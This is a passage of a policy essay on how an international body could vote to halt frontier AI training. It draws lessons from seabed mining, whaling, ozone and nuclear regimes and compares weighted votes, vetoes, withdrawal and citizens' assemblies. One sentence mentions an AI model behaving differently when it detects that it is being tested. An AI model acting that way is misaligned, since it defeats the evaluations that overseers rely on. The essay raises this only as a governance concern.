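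Nauru's request also gave opponents of mining a date to organise around. In June 2022, states formed an alliance for a moratorium. A campaigner told Mongabay (2022) that the alliance had no power to impose one but had the "authority of persuasion". Later that year, Germany joined Palau, Fiji, Samoa, Micronesia, New Zealand, Costa Rica, Chile, Spain, Ecuador and Panama in calling for a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Greenpeace UK counted 32 supporters in 2024, and Croatia became the 38th in 2025, according to Living Oceans' *A global call to halt deep-sea mining* (2025). Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026) reports that Mauritius, Mozambique and the Republic of Congo brought the number to 46 last summer.

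These states are far from having the votes to pass a moratorium. The required two-thirds majority would be 115 votes if every member state attended the Assembly and voted. Only 85 sent representatives in July 2026, but passing a moratorium would still have taken 57 votes, and the proposal would probably have needed the Council's recommendation first.

States that favour a pause do not need to win a vote as long as the mining rules require consensus, because any one of them on the Council can withhold its agreement. RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026) confirms that the Authority has never authorised commercial mining, so opponents have had a pause in practice for as long as companies kept to the Authority's procedure.

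The pause on seabed mining is easier to maintain than a halt on AI training would be, because nobody has ever mined the deep seabed commercially and so no company has to close a working business. Contractors have only slowed their exploration, which they blame on the missing rules. AI companies would have to stop something they already do and have built data centres for.

### The American route around the Authority

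The Metals Company could also seek a licence under the US Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which lets the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) license mining in international waters. The act was largely unused until 24 April 2025, when President Trump ordered officials to speed up licences and permits. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025) promised American leadership in seabed minerals "both within and beyond national jurisdiction".

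The company's American subsidiary applied for many of the same areas that its other subsidiaries were exploring under contracts with the Authority. Leticia Carvalho, the Authority's secretary-general, had already warned that mining without its permission would violate international law. The United States replied at the July 2026 session that the applications met all applicable requirements and that it had not yet approved any. Japan had to leave the whaling commission before it could ignore the moratorium, but the United States did not have to withdraw from the Authority because it had never joined.

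Because the Authority could not give the US government orders, it turned to its contractors. It opened an inquiry in July 2025, and in January 2026 Carvalho asked 21 contractors to report anything that might put them in breach. All answered that they had nothing to report, and two called the request unlawful. NORI and a sister company that Tonga sponsors then took the Authority to the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) describes this as the first contentious case the chamber has heard.

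On 18 July 2026 the tribunal let the inquiry continue but told the Authority to respect the companies' right to a fair process. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, on the technical commission's recommendation. Greenpeace called this a reward for a company with ties to unlawful mining plans. But the 1994 agreement requires the Council to grant an extension if a contractor has worked in good faith and circumstances beyond its control have delayed it. NORI could cite the Council's failure to finish the rules as such a circumstance.

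The members all reaffirmed that only the Authority may regulate mining in international waters. They then failed to agree whether to ask the tribunal for an opinion on mining outside the treaty.

In September NOAA certified the company's exploration application, an early step towards a licence. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) announced a lawsuit alleging that the agency kept the relevant documents from the public. On 9 November the company said it expected decisions on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). The leases that the US government awarded later that month cover American federal waters, where the Authority has no jurisdiction,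 according to Tomassoni's *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases* (2026).

Members may still have some leverage over mining under an American licence. Greenpeace argues that the Netherlands, Canada and Britain have a legal duty to stop their companies, ports and investors from supporting it. Doing so would use their control over suppliers, as the Netherlands could with chipmaking machines, and might achieve more than their votes on the Council. This kind of leverage would be weaker against a training run if the developer already had the chips.

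The American position of staying outside the treaty would do more damage to an AI halt than to seabed regulation. One mine would affect part of the Pacific, but the United States could continue most frontier training outside an AI treaty, much as if it had joined and opted out.

### Small island states on both sides

Nauru's government welcomed the contract extension. Its ambassador, David Aingimea, said the priority was to protect Nauru's role as a sponsoring state. According to PINA, he wanted rules workable for small islands. Nauru also has a financial interest. Greenpeace International reports that NORI will pay Nauru's government if The Metals Company mines under an American licence.

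Palau's president, Surangel Whipps, has called seabed mining "gambling with the future of Pacific Island children". In July 2026, Vanuatu asked the Assembly to examine whether the scientific evidence was good enough to support decisions on mining. Tuvalu once sponsored exploration, backed a pause in 2024, and is now working with France and Panama for a ban, according to MiningMX's *Deep-sea mining sparks fierce global debate ahead of COP31* (2026).

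Fiji and Nauru share a Council seat. Fiji, an early supporter of a pause, won a term for 2023 to 2026, agreeing that Nauru would take over for the last two years. Nauru has been elected for 2027 to 2030 and will hand the seat back to Fiji for 2029 and 2030. Partway through the term, the "special interest" of small islands will therefore pass to a state with a different position on mining, even though the islands' exposure to mining will not have changed.

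The prospect of sharing the proceeds has not united developing countries either. Members have yet to agree how to divide the money, and one delegate suggested in July that mining might earn the Authority "little money". A company is offering to pay Nauru directly, while copper exporters such as Zambia would mainly face a new competitor.

A chamber for developing countries can protect them only when most of its members agree. Governments would probably split over AI much as they have over seabed mining, depending on whether they had or expected to get a data centre. The Metals Company found small states to sponsor it, and an AI company could similarly look for a government that would provide a site and vote in its favour.

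## Who should have a vote on a halt, and how much it should count

A data centre in Virginia, unlike the deep seabed, is not common property, so states without frontier developers need a different argument for a vote on what happens there. Political philosophers usually begin with the *all-affected principle*, which holds that anyone affected by a collective decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray 2024, *The All-Affected Principle*). Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, justifies this on the ground that people without a say are likely to live under forces they can hardly control.

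Applied to a training halt, the argument goes like this:

1. People have a claim to share in decisions that affect their vital interests.
2. A decision on whether to halt dangerous training affects everyone's vital interests.
3. Every state should therefore share in that decision.

In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, the philosopher Robert Goodin (2024) argues that people should have a vote on decisions that affect them, including those made by foreign governments. He thinks it once made sense to draw electorates on a map, because people had their most frequent and important dealings with those who lived nearby. Before American warships arrived in 1853, for example, a Japanese electorate would have included nearly everyone whom Japanese decisions affected. Governments can now harm people thousands of miles away. Goodin would still leave local matters to local voters.

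People affected by a decision do not always get a vote on it, even within one country. When a company chooses between two job applicants, it may change the life of the one it rejects, but that person can demand at most a fair process. A "share" in a decision on AI could likewise mean a hearing, or access to the evidence. But a rejected applicant can apply elsewhere, and the fact that nobody can move away from a dangerous model that has spread around the world seems a good reason to ask for more than a hearing.

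Showing that training affects everyone is harder, because most training runs have hurt nobody. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, note that versions of the principle differ on whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone. If only actual harm counted, people could not prove their claim to a vote until after the vote, so possible harm has to count, at least when it is serious and not far-fetched.

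A state's claim to a vote on a halt does not depend on whether larger models are dangerous. Even if they pose no danger, as a sceptic such as Argentina's president might argue, a halt would affect Argentines by keeping better models from them.

A rival principle gives the vote to the people a law would bind. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, find serious difficulties with it and suggest treating it as a part of the all-affected principle. The rival principle is not enough on its own. For example, if a council declines to order a halt to AI training, its decision binds nobody, so the principle gives people in Kenya no claim to vote on it, even though the model a company then trains could harm them.

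### Tuvalu and India

The argument moves from claims about people to a conclusion about states, whose populations differ enormously. If each of the 193 UN members has one vote, Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have as much say as India's 1.46 billion, so each Tuvaluan has about 146,000 times as much say as each Indian.

The table compares this with votes weighted by population and by economic output. It uses rounded figures, with a world population of 8.2 billion and world output of $117 trillion a year.

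| State | One vote each | By population | By output | Half population, half output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuvalu | 0.5% | 0.0001% | 0.00005% | 0.0001% |
| Nigeria | 0.5% | 2.9% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| India | 0.5% | 18% | 3.5% | 11% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | 17% | 17% |
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | 26% | 15% |

Suppose a halt needs two-thirds of the votes. If each state had one vote, the 129 least populous states could order a halt with only about 8% of the world's people, and the 65 least populous could block one with about 1%. If votes were proportional to population, India and China could together block a halt. If they were proportional to economic output, the United States would need only two or three large allies to block one.

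Goodin's defence of equal votes does not fit a halt body well. In a national election, one voter may care most about farming and another about schools, but their stakes roughly even out over the full range of laws, so one vote each is fair. A water board decides only one kind of question, and some people have more at stake in every decision it makes. Goodin thinks that votes on such a body might have to be weighted by people's stakes. A council that only ordered and lifted halts would have the same problem. The case for equal votes would be stronger if the council also decided on access to models and aid for poorer members.

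Angell and Huseby would weight every vote by how much the decision affects the voter. They imagine three people voting on three proposals, each of which matters a great deal to a different person and little to the other two. If all votes count equally, the two with little at stake can defeat each proposal. Weighting votes by stakes lets all three proposals pass, so everyone gets the result that matters most to them.

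The stakes are hard to measure. Goodin points out that people who can gain votes by reporting high stakes will exaggerate, and governments surely would. Money is also a poor measure. Angell and Huseby argue that a billionaire with a large investment may have a weaker interest than a few poor people who stand to lose a place essential to their way of life. A halt could cost an American company billions of dollars, but if the danger is a model that could kill people everywhere, a Tuvaluan has as much to lose as an American, which favours allocating votes by population.

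The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative, a campaign for an AI treaty, proposes that an assembly of states write the treaty, with each state's votes initially based on both its population and its economic output. Its *Case for a much more Inclusive and Democratic Treaty-Making for AI* (2024) cites the huge differences in power between states and the three billion people who cannot read or have no internet access. The paper gives no formula for combining population and output, so the half-and-half column in the table is only one possibility.

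This weighting solves the Tuvalu problem and makes the assembly more attractive to large states, but it leaves the smallest states with almost no votes. Nigeria would have about half the votes its population alone would give it, because its people are poor. If an AI boom enlarged the American economy, the United States would gain votes on whether to restrain AI. The proposal covers only votes on writing a treaty, so the assembly's members would still have to agree on voting rules for a halt.

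The campaign takes its inspiration from the drafting of the American constitution in 1787. The delegates had much the same dispute between large and small states. They settled it by giving each state two seats in the Senate and dividing the House of Representatives by population, so that a law would need a majority in both chambers. A halt body could copy this by requiring a majority of states that also represented a majority of the world's people.

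### Governments that do not speak for their people

If votes were weighted by population, China's government would cast 17% of them on behalf of 1.4 billion people who cannot vote it out of office. Giving each state one vote would not avoid this problem, since a dictator's vote would count as much as an elected government's.

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, ask what gives an international body the right to rule. If a body has that right, its members have a reason to follow even the rules they think are mistaken. This matters for a halt because some governments will always think the danger is exaggerated.

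They reject the idea that a body is legitimate if states consent to it. A government that abuses its people cannot make a body legitimate by consenting to it, and if every state had to consent, tyrannies could veto any institution. Consent by democracies is better, but a weak democracy may have little real choice about joining. MIRI's drafts, for example, penalise states that refuse to join. Democracies also tend to neglect foreigners, including people whose own governments do not represent them.

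Buchanan and Keohane argue that giving every person in the world an equal say is not yet possible either. There is no worldwide public that debates common problems, and elections alone would not provide the free press and legal protections that make democracy worth having.

Their own standard is less demanding. A body should normally have the continuing consent of democracies that respect rights. It should not persist in serious injustice, should provide benefits that states cannot get without it, and should keep to its own procedures and goals. It should also justify its main decisions in public and give outsiders enough information to challenge both those decisions and whose interests the body serves.

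A council with unequal votes could meet this standard. MIRI's two-member council would struggle to, because China is not a democracy and the technical body would have to share its full information only with the two governments. A halt body could still be legitimate if the United States opposed it. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of a body created to restrain unjust wars, which would hardly become illegitimate because a democracy waging such a war objected to it.

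An elected government may also vote against what most of its citizens want. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55% to 77% of American adults said AI was moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. The polls asked different questions, though, and people who want slower AI may not want a foreign majority to stop American companies.

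### What a mistaken vote would cost

A council could halt the training of a safe model, so that people lose its benefits, or fail to halt the training of a dangerous one, whose harm may spread to every country. Either mistake would hurt some countries more than others.

Let *p* be the probability that the next model is dangerous, *D* the damage a country avoids by halting a dangerous model, and *B* the benefit it loses by halting a safe one. A country should want a halt if *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *B* / (*B* + *D*).

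Suppose *D* is 9 for two countries, but *B* is 1 for the first and 3 for the second. The first country, which has less to lose from a halt, should support one once the probability of danger passes 10%, while the second should wait until it passes 25%. If all the experts agree on 15%, the first should vote for a halt and the second against it, even though both have read the evidence correctly.

Poor countries are hard to place. A country with few doctors might gain a lot from a better medical model, so *B* could be large if the model would have reached it. But the UN's scientific panel thinks that poorer countries are less able to absorb and repair damage from AI, so *D* could be large too. Nigeria and Barbados could therefore reasonably disagree about a halt.

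A needless halt is easier to reverse than the spread of a dangerous model. The council can lift the halt after three months, and the company can then train its model, but it may be impossible to recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. This is a reason to make a short halt easy to start and to require more support for a long one, which does more harm if it turns out to be unnecessary.

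### The case for giving frontier states more votes

The United States and China would bear most of the immediate burden of a halt. Their companies have paid for data centres expecting better models, and their governments would have to admit foreign inspectors and give up a possible military advantage. If a state's voting power should reflect its stake in the decision, this is a reason to give these two states more votes.

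States with frontier developers also have more of the relevant knowledge. A body deciding on a halt has to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon, or whether it behaved differently because it detected that it was being tested. Most governments lack the staff to make these judgments. They might vote to halt a safe run because of a scare, or to let a dangerous one continue because its developer had offered them cheap access. Japan's experience with whaling suggests that small states' votes can be bought cheaply.

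The most serious problem is that the frontier states might refuse to obey. Buchanan and Keohane accept that a body has a weaker claim to rule if it cannot do the job that justifies its existence. They also think weak states generally have less to fear from powerful states that dominate an institution than from powerful states acting outside one. People in Tuvalu would be safer with no vote in a council that the United States and China obeyed than with one of 193 votes in a council they ignored.

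*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is even more pessimistic. It expresses doubt that a durable global regime is possible, partly because enforcing limits on AI might require worldwide surveillance. It recommends that the United States concentrate on domestic rules that other countries could adopt later.

These are good reasons to give the frontier states enough power to keep them in the agreement, possibly including a veto, but weaker reasons to deny every other state a vote. Expertise mainly helps in estimating *p*, the probability of danger. An engineer in California has no special knowledge of what a Kenyan hospital would lose in a halt, or of how much risk Kenyans should accept. A technical panel could estimate the danger and let the states decide what to do about it. The panel would need experts from outside the AI companies, because those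 companies would lose money in a halt.

Some of the frontier states' expertise came from other countries. Okolo and Raji cite an estimate that 42% of top AI talent moves abroad, with the United States attracting the largest share. Weighting votes by expertise would therefore shift voting power from the countries that educated researchers to the countries that recruited them.

Bearing the cost of complying is also a weak reason for extra votes. The owner of a polluting factory usually pays most of the cost of a pollution limit but does not get most of the votes on it. If the cost seems unfair, the people who benefit can help pay it.

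Excluding other states could also make a halt harder to enforce. A developer trying to evade it would look for a government willing to provide land and electricity, and the United Arab Emirates already has large data centres. A government that had helped write the rules would have more reason to turn the developer away. The Harnessing AI Risk Initiative thinks that preventing the spread of dangerous AI will take unprecedented compliance around the world. Buchanan and Keohane also expect moral support for an institution to be more stable than support based on self-interest or fear, because interests change and threats can lose credibility.

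This reply mainly supports votes for states that could host a large cluster. There may be a few dozen now, and there would be more as training became cheaper. Tuvalu could not power a large cluster, so its claim has to rest on fairness, whereas the Emirates can also appeal to their usefulness. The United States and China could also threaten a potential host instead of giving it a vote, and a state with a vote might still take a developer's money.

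*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) offers a possible compromise. It would make leading developers responsible for assessing and governing the risks of their models, while protecting the right of affected parties to supervise them. If that right included access to test results and a duty to answer questions, it would be worth having even without a vote. But a state that could only supervise could not stop a training run if the answers were unsatisfactory.

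### Choosing people by lottery

All of these arrangements leave the voting to governments. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, want ordinary people to help decide how fast AI advances. Their *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (2023), they and Andrew Sorota called for choosing citizens at random to govern AI.

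Landemore and Tang's argument depends on what kind of race the United States and China are in. They compare it to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. Every hunter prefers the stag and settles for a hare only out of fear that the others will leave.

Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 3 to each country, racing is worth 2 whatever the rival does, and slowing down alone is worth 0. Each country should then slow down if it thinks there is more than a two-thirds chance that its rival will too. Inspections can make each country more confident that the other will slow down. Landemore and Tang think the inspections also need a witness both sides trust, and that evaluators hired by the companies and using thresholds the companies set could not reassure a rival government. They want the citizens' assembly to help provide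 that trust.

If racing against a rival that has slowed down is instead worth 4, each country should race even if it is certain that the other will stop, so a trusted witness does not help. President Trump seems to see the race this way, since he told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. If they are right, the task is to persuade governments of the danger, and an assembly might help with that too.

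A lottery avoids the dispute over how to weight states. In an assembly of 1,000 people drawn at random from the world's population, about 178 would be Indian, 172 Chinese and 42 American. About one assembly in 800 would include a Tuvaluan, but each Tuvaluan would have the same chance of selection as anyone else. The members would not take instructions from a government, so people in dictatorships would have some representation. Most people would still have no part in the assembly. In a discussion published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Tang concedes that this is true even with a sample of 10,000, and suggests adding local meetings that anyone can join.

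Speed is a bigger problem. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), sets out a three-stage process for writing a constitution for AI, not for ordering halts. AI chatbots would first ask people around the world what they want from AI, which could produce a draft within months. People would then discuss it online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one, which could take years, so a training run could be over before this last stage had properly begun.

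The fast first stage is also the least representative. Landemore would run it through companies such as OpenAI, Google and Meta, because their products already reach about a billion people each, but admits that the result would have limited legitimacy. Okolo and Raji report that only 27% of people in low-income countries have internet access. The companies would also be summarising public opinion on whether to restrain them, and their models may distort the answers. Landemore cites an investigation of 25 models, which found that the models' values are often more extreme than those of the average person surveyed across 88 countries.

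An assembly would be more useful before and after an emergency than during one. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that citizens could set limits in advance on what officials may do, and later review whether they acted legitimately. For a halt, citizens could decide beforehand how likely a disaster must be before officials issue an interim order, so that officials could act within hours. Setting this threshold is partly a judgment about how to weigh lost benefits against possible harm, so not everyone needs to be an AI expert.

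Governments would still be free to ignore the assembly. Landemore expects a global constitution for AI to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court can enforce the declaration, but governments that violate it damage their reputations. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises the emphasis on assemblies of this kind and argues for more attention to the lasting publics on which democracy depends. Unions, parties and campaign groups can keep pressing a government for years after an assembly ends.

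The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizens' deliberation central to international AI governance, published recommendations in July 2026 for the next UN Global Dialogue. Landemore also sees the UN as the natural host for a final global assembly. UN backing would give the assembly more standing, but it would also involve the governments that the assembly is supposed to be independent of. China's government could refuse to let organisers recruit freely, or could pressure the people they chose. Without Chinese members, an assembly of 1,000 would leave out about a sixth of humanity and one of the two countries whose companies it most needs to restrain.

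## The same halt vote under five rules

Imagine a body with 30 member states. Two are frontier states, six control part of the chip supply or host large data centres, and the other 22 do neither. The older regimes and MIRI's drafts suggest five rules for a vote on halting training:

- a simple majority, as on the nuclear agency's board
- three-quarters, as in the whaling commission
- two-thirds with a double majority of frontier and non-frontier states, modelled on the ozone treaty
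- two-thirds with chamber voting, modelled on the seabed council, so that a majority of any of the three groups can block
- a council of the two frontier states that decides by consensus, as in MIRI's second draft

In Vote A, one frontier state opposes the halt. The other supports it, along with five of the six suppliers and hosts and 18 of the remaining 22 states, so the count is 24 to 6. In Vote B, both frontier states want a halt, but most other governments fear that it will cut off their access to AI. Only two suppliers and hosts and six of the 22 remaining states vote yes, so the halt loses by 10 to 20.

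| Rule | Votes needed | Fewest opponents that defeat a halt | Vote A | Vote B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 16 | Any 15 | Passes | Fails |
| Three-quarters | 23 | Any 8 | Passes | Fails |
| Two-thirds, double majority | 20, including both frontier states | Either frontier state, or any 11 | Fails | Fails |
| Two-thirds, chamber voting | 20 | Both frontier states, 4 suppliers and hosts, or any 11 | Passes | Fails |
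| Two-member council | 2 | Either frontier state | Fails | Passes |

Some of the protections in these rules have no effect. The double majority requires support from 15 of the 28 non-frontier states, but any proposal with 20 votes already has at least 18 of them. In practice it is a two-thirds rule with a veto for each frontier state. The 22 states without chips or data centres also gain nothing from their own chamber, because it would take 12 of them to block a halt there, and any 11 members can already deny a halt the two-thirds majority it needs.

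The six suppliers and hosts gain a lot from having their own chamber. Suppose Vote A still had 24 supporters, but only two were suppliers or hosts and 21 came from the large group. The halt would still pass under the simple-majority and three-quarters rules, but under chamber voting the four opposed suppliers and hosts would defeat it.

### Why a group of two is different

The double majority and chamber voting both require 20 votes, and both put the frontier states in their own group. They treat Vote A differently because the two frontier states split evenly. Under the double majority, a majority of each group must support the halt, so the split blocks it. Under chamber voting, a group can block the halt only if a majority of its members vote against it, so the frontier states do not block it.

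The table shows how many opponents within a group can block a proposal under each wording, if all its members vote.

| Members in the group | A majority must support | No majority may oppose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 |
| 22 | 11 | 12 |

The wordings differ by at most one vote, and only in groups with an even number of members. One vote hardly matters in a group of 22, but in a group of two it determines whether each member has a veto.

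The seabed council uses both wordings, according to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI of UNCLOS* (1994). An even split in one of its four-member chambers therefore does not block an ordinary decision, but it does block the rejection of a mining plan.

A third frontier state would remove the vetoes that the double majority creates, because blocking a halt would then take two of the three. The United States and China would therefore both have a reason to define "frontier state" narrowly. If the definition were based on a fixed amount of computing, a French company could end the American veto by training one large model, so governments would probably fight over the definition as hard as over the voting rule.

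Abstentions can also change the result. If the double majority counts only the states that vote, the reluctant frontier state in Vote A has to vote no to stop the halt. If it abstains, the only frontier vote counted is the other state's yes, and the halt passes. By abstaining, a government with doubts could let a halt go ahead without endorsing it.

### What the votes would change

If the objector in Vote A ignored the halt, the order would bind only its rival. The rival would probably insist that the order apply only if both complied, which would restore the objector's veto. Five of the six suppliers and hosts supported the halt, and they could still use the vote to justify withholding chips for later training runs.

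The failure of Vote B matters less than it seems, because the two frontier states could still stop their own companies from training the same day. They would lack the authority to inspect data centres elsewhere, though, and four of the six suppliers and hosts voted no. A two-member council could order the halt, but it would need those same governments to help enforce it.

The default matters more than the voting rule. Suppose training above a limit is illegal unless the body votes to permit it, and every state that wanted a halt votes against permission. In Vote A, only six states want to permit training, so the ban stays under all five rules. In Vote B, 20 do, which is enough under a simple majority but not under three-quarters, and the two frontier states block permission under the other three rules. The ban survives in nine of the ten cases, whereas a halt passed in four under the original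 default.

Governments could build this default into the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips that enforce rules approved by several governments and fall back to stricter rules if the approval expires. Small computations would always be allowed. A veto would then block development rather than the halt. The paper suggests this could be good, because AI development would need the consent of all the major stakeholders. It also predicts that major states would reject an arrangement that could shut them out of frontier research indefinitely.

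### The 1982 whaling vote under the same rules

The five rules can be tested on real votes from the whaling moratorium. Eight members of the International Whaling Commission still had whaling industries in 1982, and all but Spain voted against the ban, according to EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect*. A Dutch report on the meeting, van Beek's *Kort verslag van de 34ste jaarvergadering van de Internationale Walvisvaart Commissie*, estimates each country's share of the 1983 catch quota. The seven opponents' shares add up to 99%, including 38% for Japan and 27% for the Soviet Union.

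The whaling ban won by 25 votes to 7, enough to pass by either a simple majority or three-quarters. It would have failed under the other three rules if the whaling states were treated as the frontier states. Only one of the eight whaling states supported it, too few for a double majority, and the other seven opposed it, enough to defeat it under chamber voting. A council of Japan and the Soviet Union would have rejected it unanimously.

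Governments would have bargained differently under another rule, so this does not prove that a moratorium would have been impossible under one. But the members that carried out the activity had no group of their own that could block the ban. They did have the right to exempt themselves, and that right would be much more damaging in an AI halt.

### Did size make the older bodies slow?

| Body | Who votes | Who can block | Time to a decision | What dissenters did |
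|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear agency's board | 35 members, usually 13 designated and 22 elected | Half of those voting | Three years to the first finding against Iran, seven to the second | Iran kept enriching uranium and later suspended cooperation |
| Whaling commission | Every member | Just over a quarter of those voting | Ten years from the first proposal to the moratorium | Some objected, some hunted under research permits, and some left |
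| Ozone treaty | Every member, in two groups | Half of either group, or just over a third of all votes | At least a year for a tighter limit | India and China stayed out until the terms improved |
| Seabed council | 36 members, most of them in four chambers | A majority of any chamber, or just over a third of all votes; any one member for the mining rules | Mining rules still unfinished after 12 years | The United States never joined and may issue its own licences |

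The nuclear board and the seabed council are almost the same size, but the board can pass a resolution in a day because it needs only a majority, while the council needs consensus on its mining rules. The small difference in size would not explain the difference in speed, though part of it arises because a mining code takes much longer to write than a finding that one country broke an agreement.

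Two governments can also be slow to agree. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons followed nine years of intermittent negotiation between the United States and the Soviet Union. That is nearly as long as the whaling commission took to adopt its moratorium. A council with a treaty already in force should be faster, but each reduction in the training limit would require a new agreement between its two members.

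Growth in the whaling commission's membership ended the delay in adopting a moratorium. The first proposal, in 1972, had only four supporters and would have failed under a simple majority rule too. By 1980 the three-quarters rule was a bigger obstacle. A Fisheries and Oceans Canada report on that year's meeting describes four moratorium proposals, two for all commercial whaling and two for sperm whales, none of which got the required majority. Reuters reported that another attempt failed in 1981 by a split of 16 to 8, with three abstentions, but the report is unclear about which side had 16 votes. If it was the supporters, the ban would have passed a year earlier than it did under a simple majority rule.

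Van Beek worried in 1982 that the recent influx of members, most of which wanted strong protection for whales, could stop the commission from working properly. Those new members gave the commission the votes for its most important decision. New members could also give an AI body the votes for a halt if they favoured one, but they could just as easily help to block it.

Disputed evidence caused most of the delay over Iran, and an AI body could have the same problem if it had to decide whether a model was dangerous. MIRI would prefer to base limits on what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. MIRI's drafts therefore base limits on the number of computing operations, which is harder to dispute.

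Ending a halt raises a similar difficulty. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that conditions that are easy to verify may be poor measures of whether the danger has passed. For example, no one can dispute whether a set date has arrived, but its arrival does not make AI safe. A panel could judge the danger more accurately, but governments might disagree with how it weighed unemployment against extinction.

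A halt would take time even if the vote were instant. MIRI's second draft gives members 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find their large chip clusters and move them to declared sites, and inspectors could not verify much before then. Consulting two governments instead of 30 would save little time in comparison, although the difference could matter in an emergency once monitoring was in place. A small council would probably also find it easier to keep intelligence secret.

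### Why leading states left

Japan lost the 1982 vote on commercial whaling but stayed in the commission for almost 37 more years. The Japan Times (2018) reported that, when announcing Japan's departure, the government said it could not resume commercial whaling as a member, which suggests that Japan left because it kept losing.

That explains why Japan wanted to leave but not why it waited so long. According to *After Withdrawal from the IWC* (Holm, 2019), Japan had considered leaving in the early 1990s, when Iceland left, but feared for its reputation. Holm, who interviewed people in Japan's whaling towns, calls the decision mainly opportunistic. Several Western governments were turning against international agreements, so leaving looked less unusual. It also let Japan end its Antarctic hunt, which needed large subsidies and attracted most of the foreign criticism. A senior figure in the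 ruling party represented a whaling district and had long campaigned for commercial whaling.

Tokyo Review's *The Whaling Controversy* (2019) adds that Japan would soon have had to decide how to replace the ageing factory ship its Antarctic fleet depended on. Repeated defeats probably convinced Japan that it could not change the rules from inside, while money and domestic politics determined when it left.

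In 2010, Japan had also offered to cut its own quota from 1,454 whales to 427 in return for an eventual end to the moratorium (Komatsu, 2019, *Hard Truths About Commercial Whaling in Japan*). Commission members that favoured conservation defeated the plan. After leaving, Japan limited its catch to 227 whales, partly because it feared lawsuits if it hunted outside its own waters. By contrast, a frontier state that left an AI halt would be unlikely to train less than it had as a member.

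Iceland is a clearer case of a state that left because it was losing. Holm reports that it left in protest after the commission rejected a new system for managing whale stocks in 1991. But whaling states had threatened to leave long before the moratorium. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *When Shaming Fails* describes Japan and others announcing in the late 1950s that they would leave over a quota dispute, though Japan stayed.

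The United States never joined the seabed authority, so it could not have left over a lost vote. The UN General Assembly adopted the revised seabed terms in 1994 by 121 votes to none, with seven abstentions, but the US Senate still did not vote on them.

In *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations* (2026), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas studied 488 withdrawals since 1914. They find that states usually leave for strategic reasons, often to obtain changes in the organisation, though leaving does them some harm. Many departures are temporary. Their 2024 study finds that losing a founding member can make an organisation end sooner, while losing an economically powerful state seems to help it survive, often because the organisation reforms or the state returns. The United States and China would be both founders and economically powerful, so these two findings give opposite predictions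 about what would happen if either left.

A halt could fail even if the organisation survived, because a state that left for a year to demand better terms would have time to complete a nine-month training run. The United States has shown that it is willing to leave international organisations. In January 2026, President Trump issued a memorandum on withdrawing from organisations and treaties "contrary to the interests of the United States" (cited in United Nations University, 2026).

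A frontier state might also leave because an outsider was catching up. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement buying enough chips to match the leaders and starting to build a data centre. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which would let members respond in time.

This is much shorter than the year in MIRI's drafts, and the whaling convention falls in between. Under the Centre for International Law's *1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling* (1946), a state that gives notice by 1 January leaves on 30 June. Other members then have a month to give notice that they will leave on the same date. An AI treaty would probably need a similar provision, because neither frontier state would want to remain bound after the other left.

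A longer notice period protects the halt only if the departing state respects it. Finke argues that states are more likely to break an agreement that leaves them too little freedom to change course. A frontier state that lost Vote A might therefore wait four months but ignore a requirement to wait twelve.

### Interim orders and a wider council

Combining these rules might preserve speed without excluding most states. MIRI's first draft already lets officials act at once and gives a 15-member council 30 days to confirm the order. If the 30 states from the example voted on confirmation and split as in Vote A, the emergency order would survive under a simple majority rule but end after 30 days if confirmation required a double majority.

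If a treaty instead copied the seabed rule for rejecting mining plans, the order would stand unless 20 states, including a majority of each group, voted to overturn it. Only six states would vote to overturn the halt in Vote A. In Vote B, 20 would, but neither frontier state would join them, so the halt would continue. Either frontier state could keep a halt going alone, because one of two states is not a majority of their group. This rule protects against a dangerous training run but could leave most members unable to end a halt they considered unnecessary.

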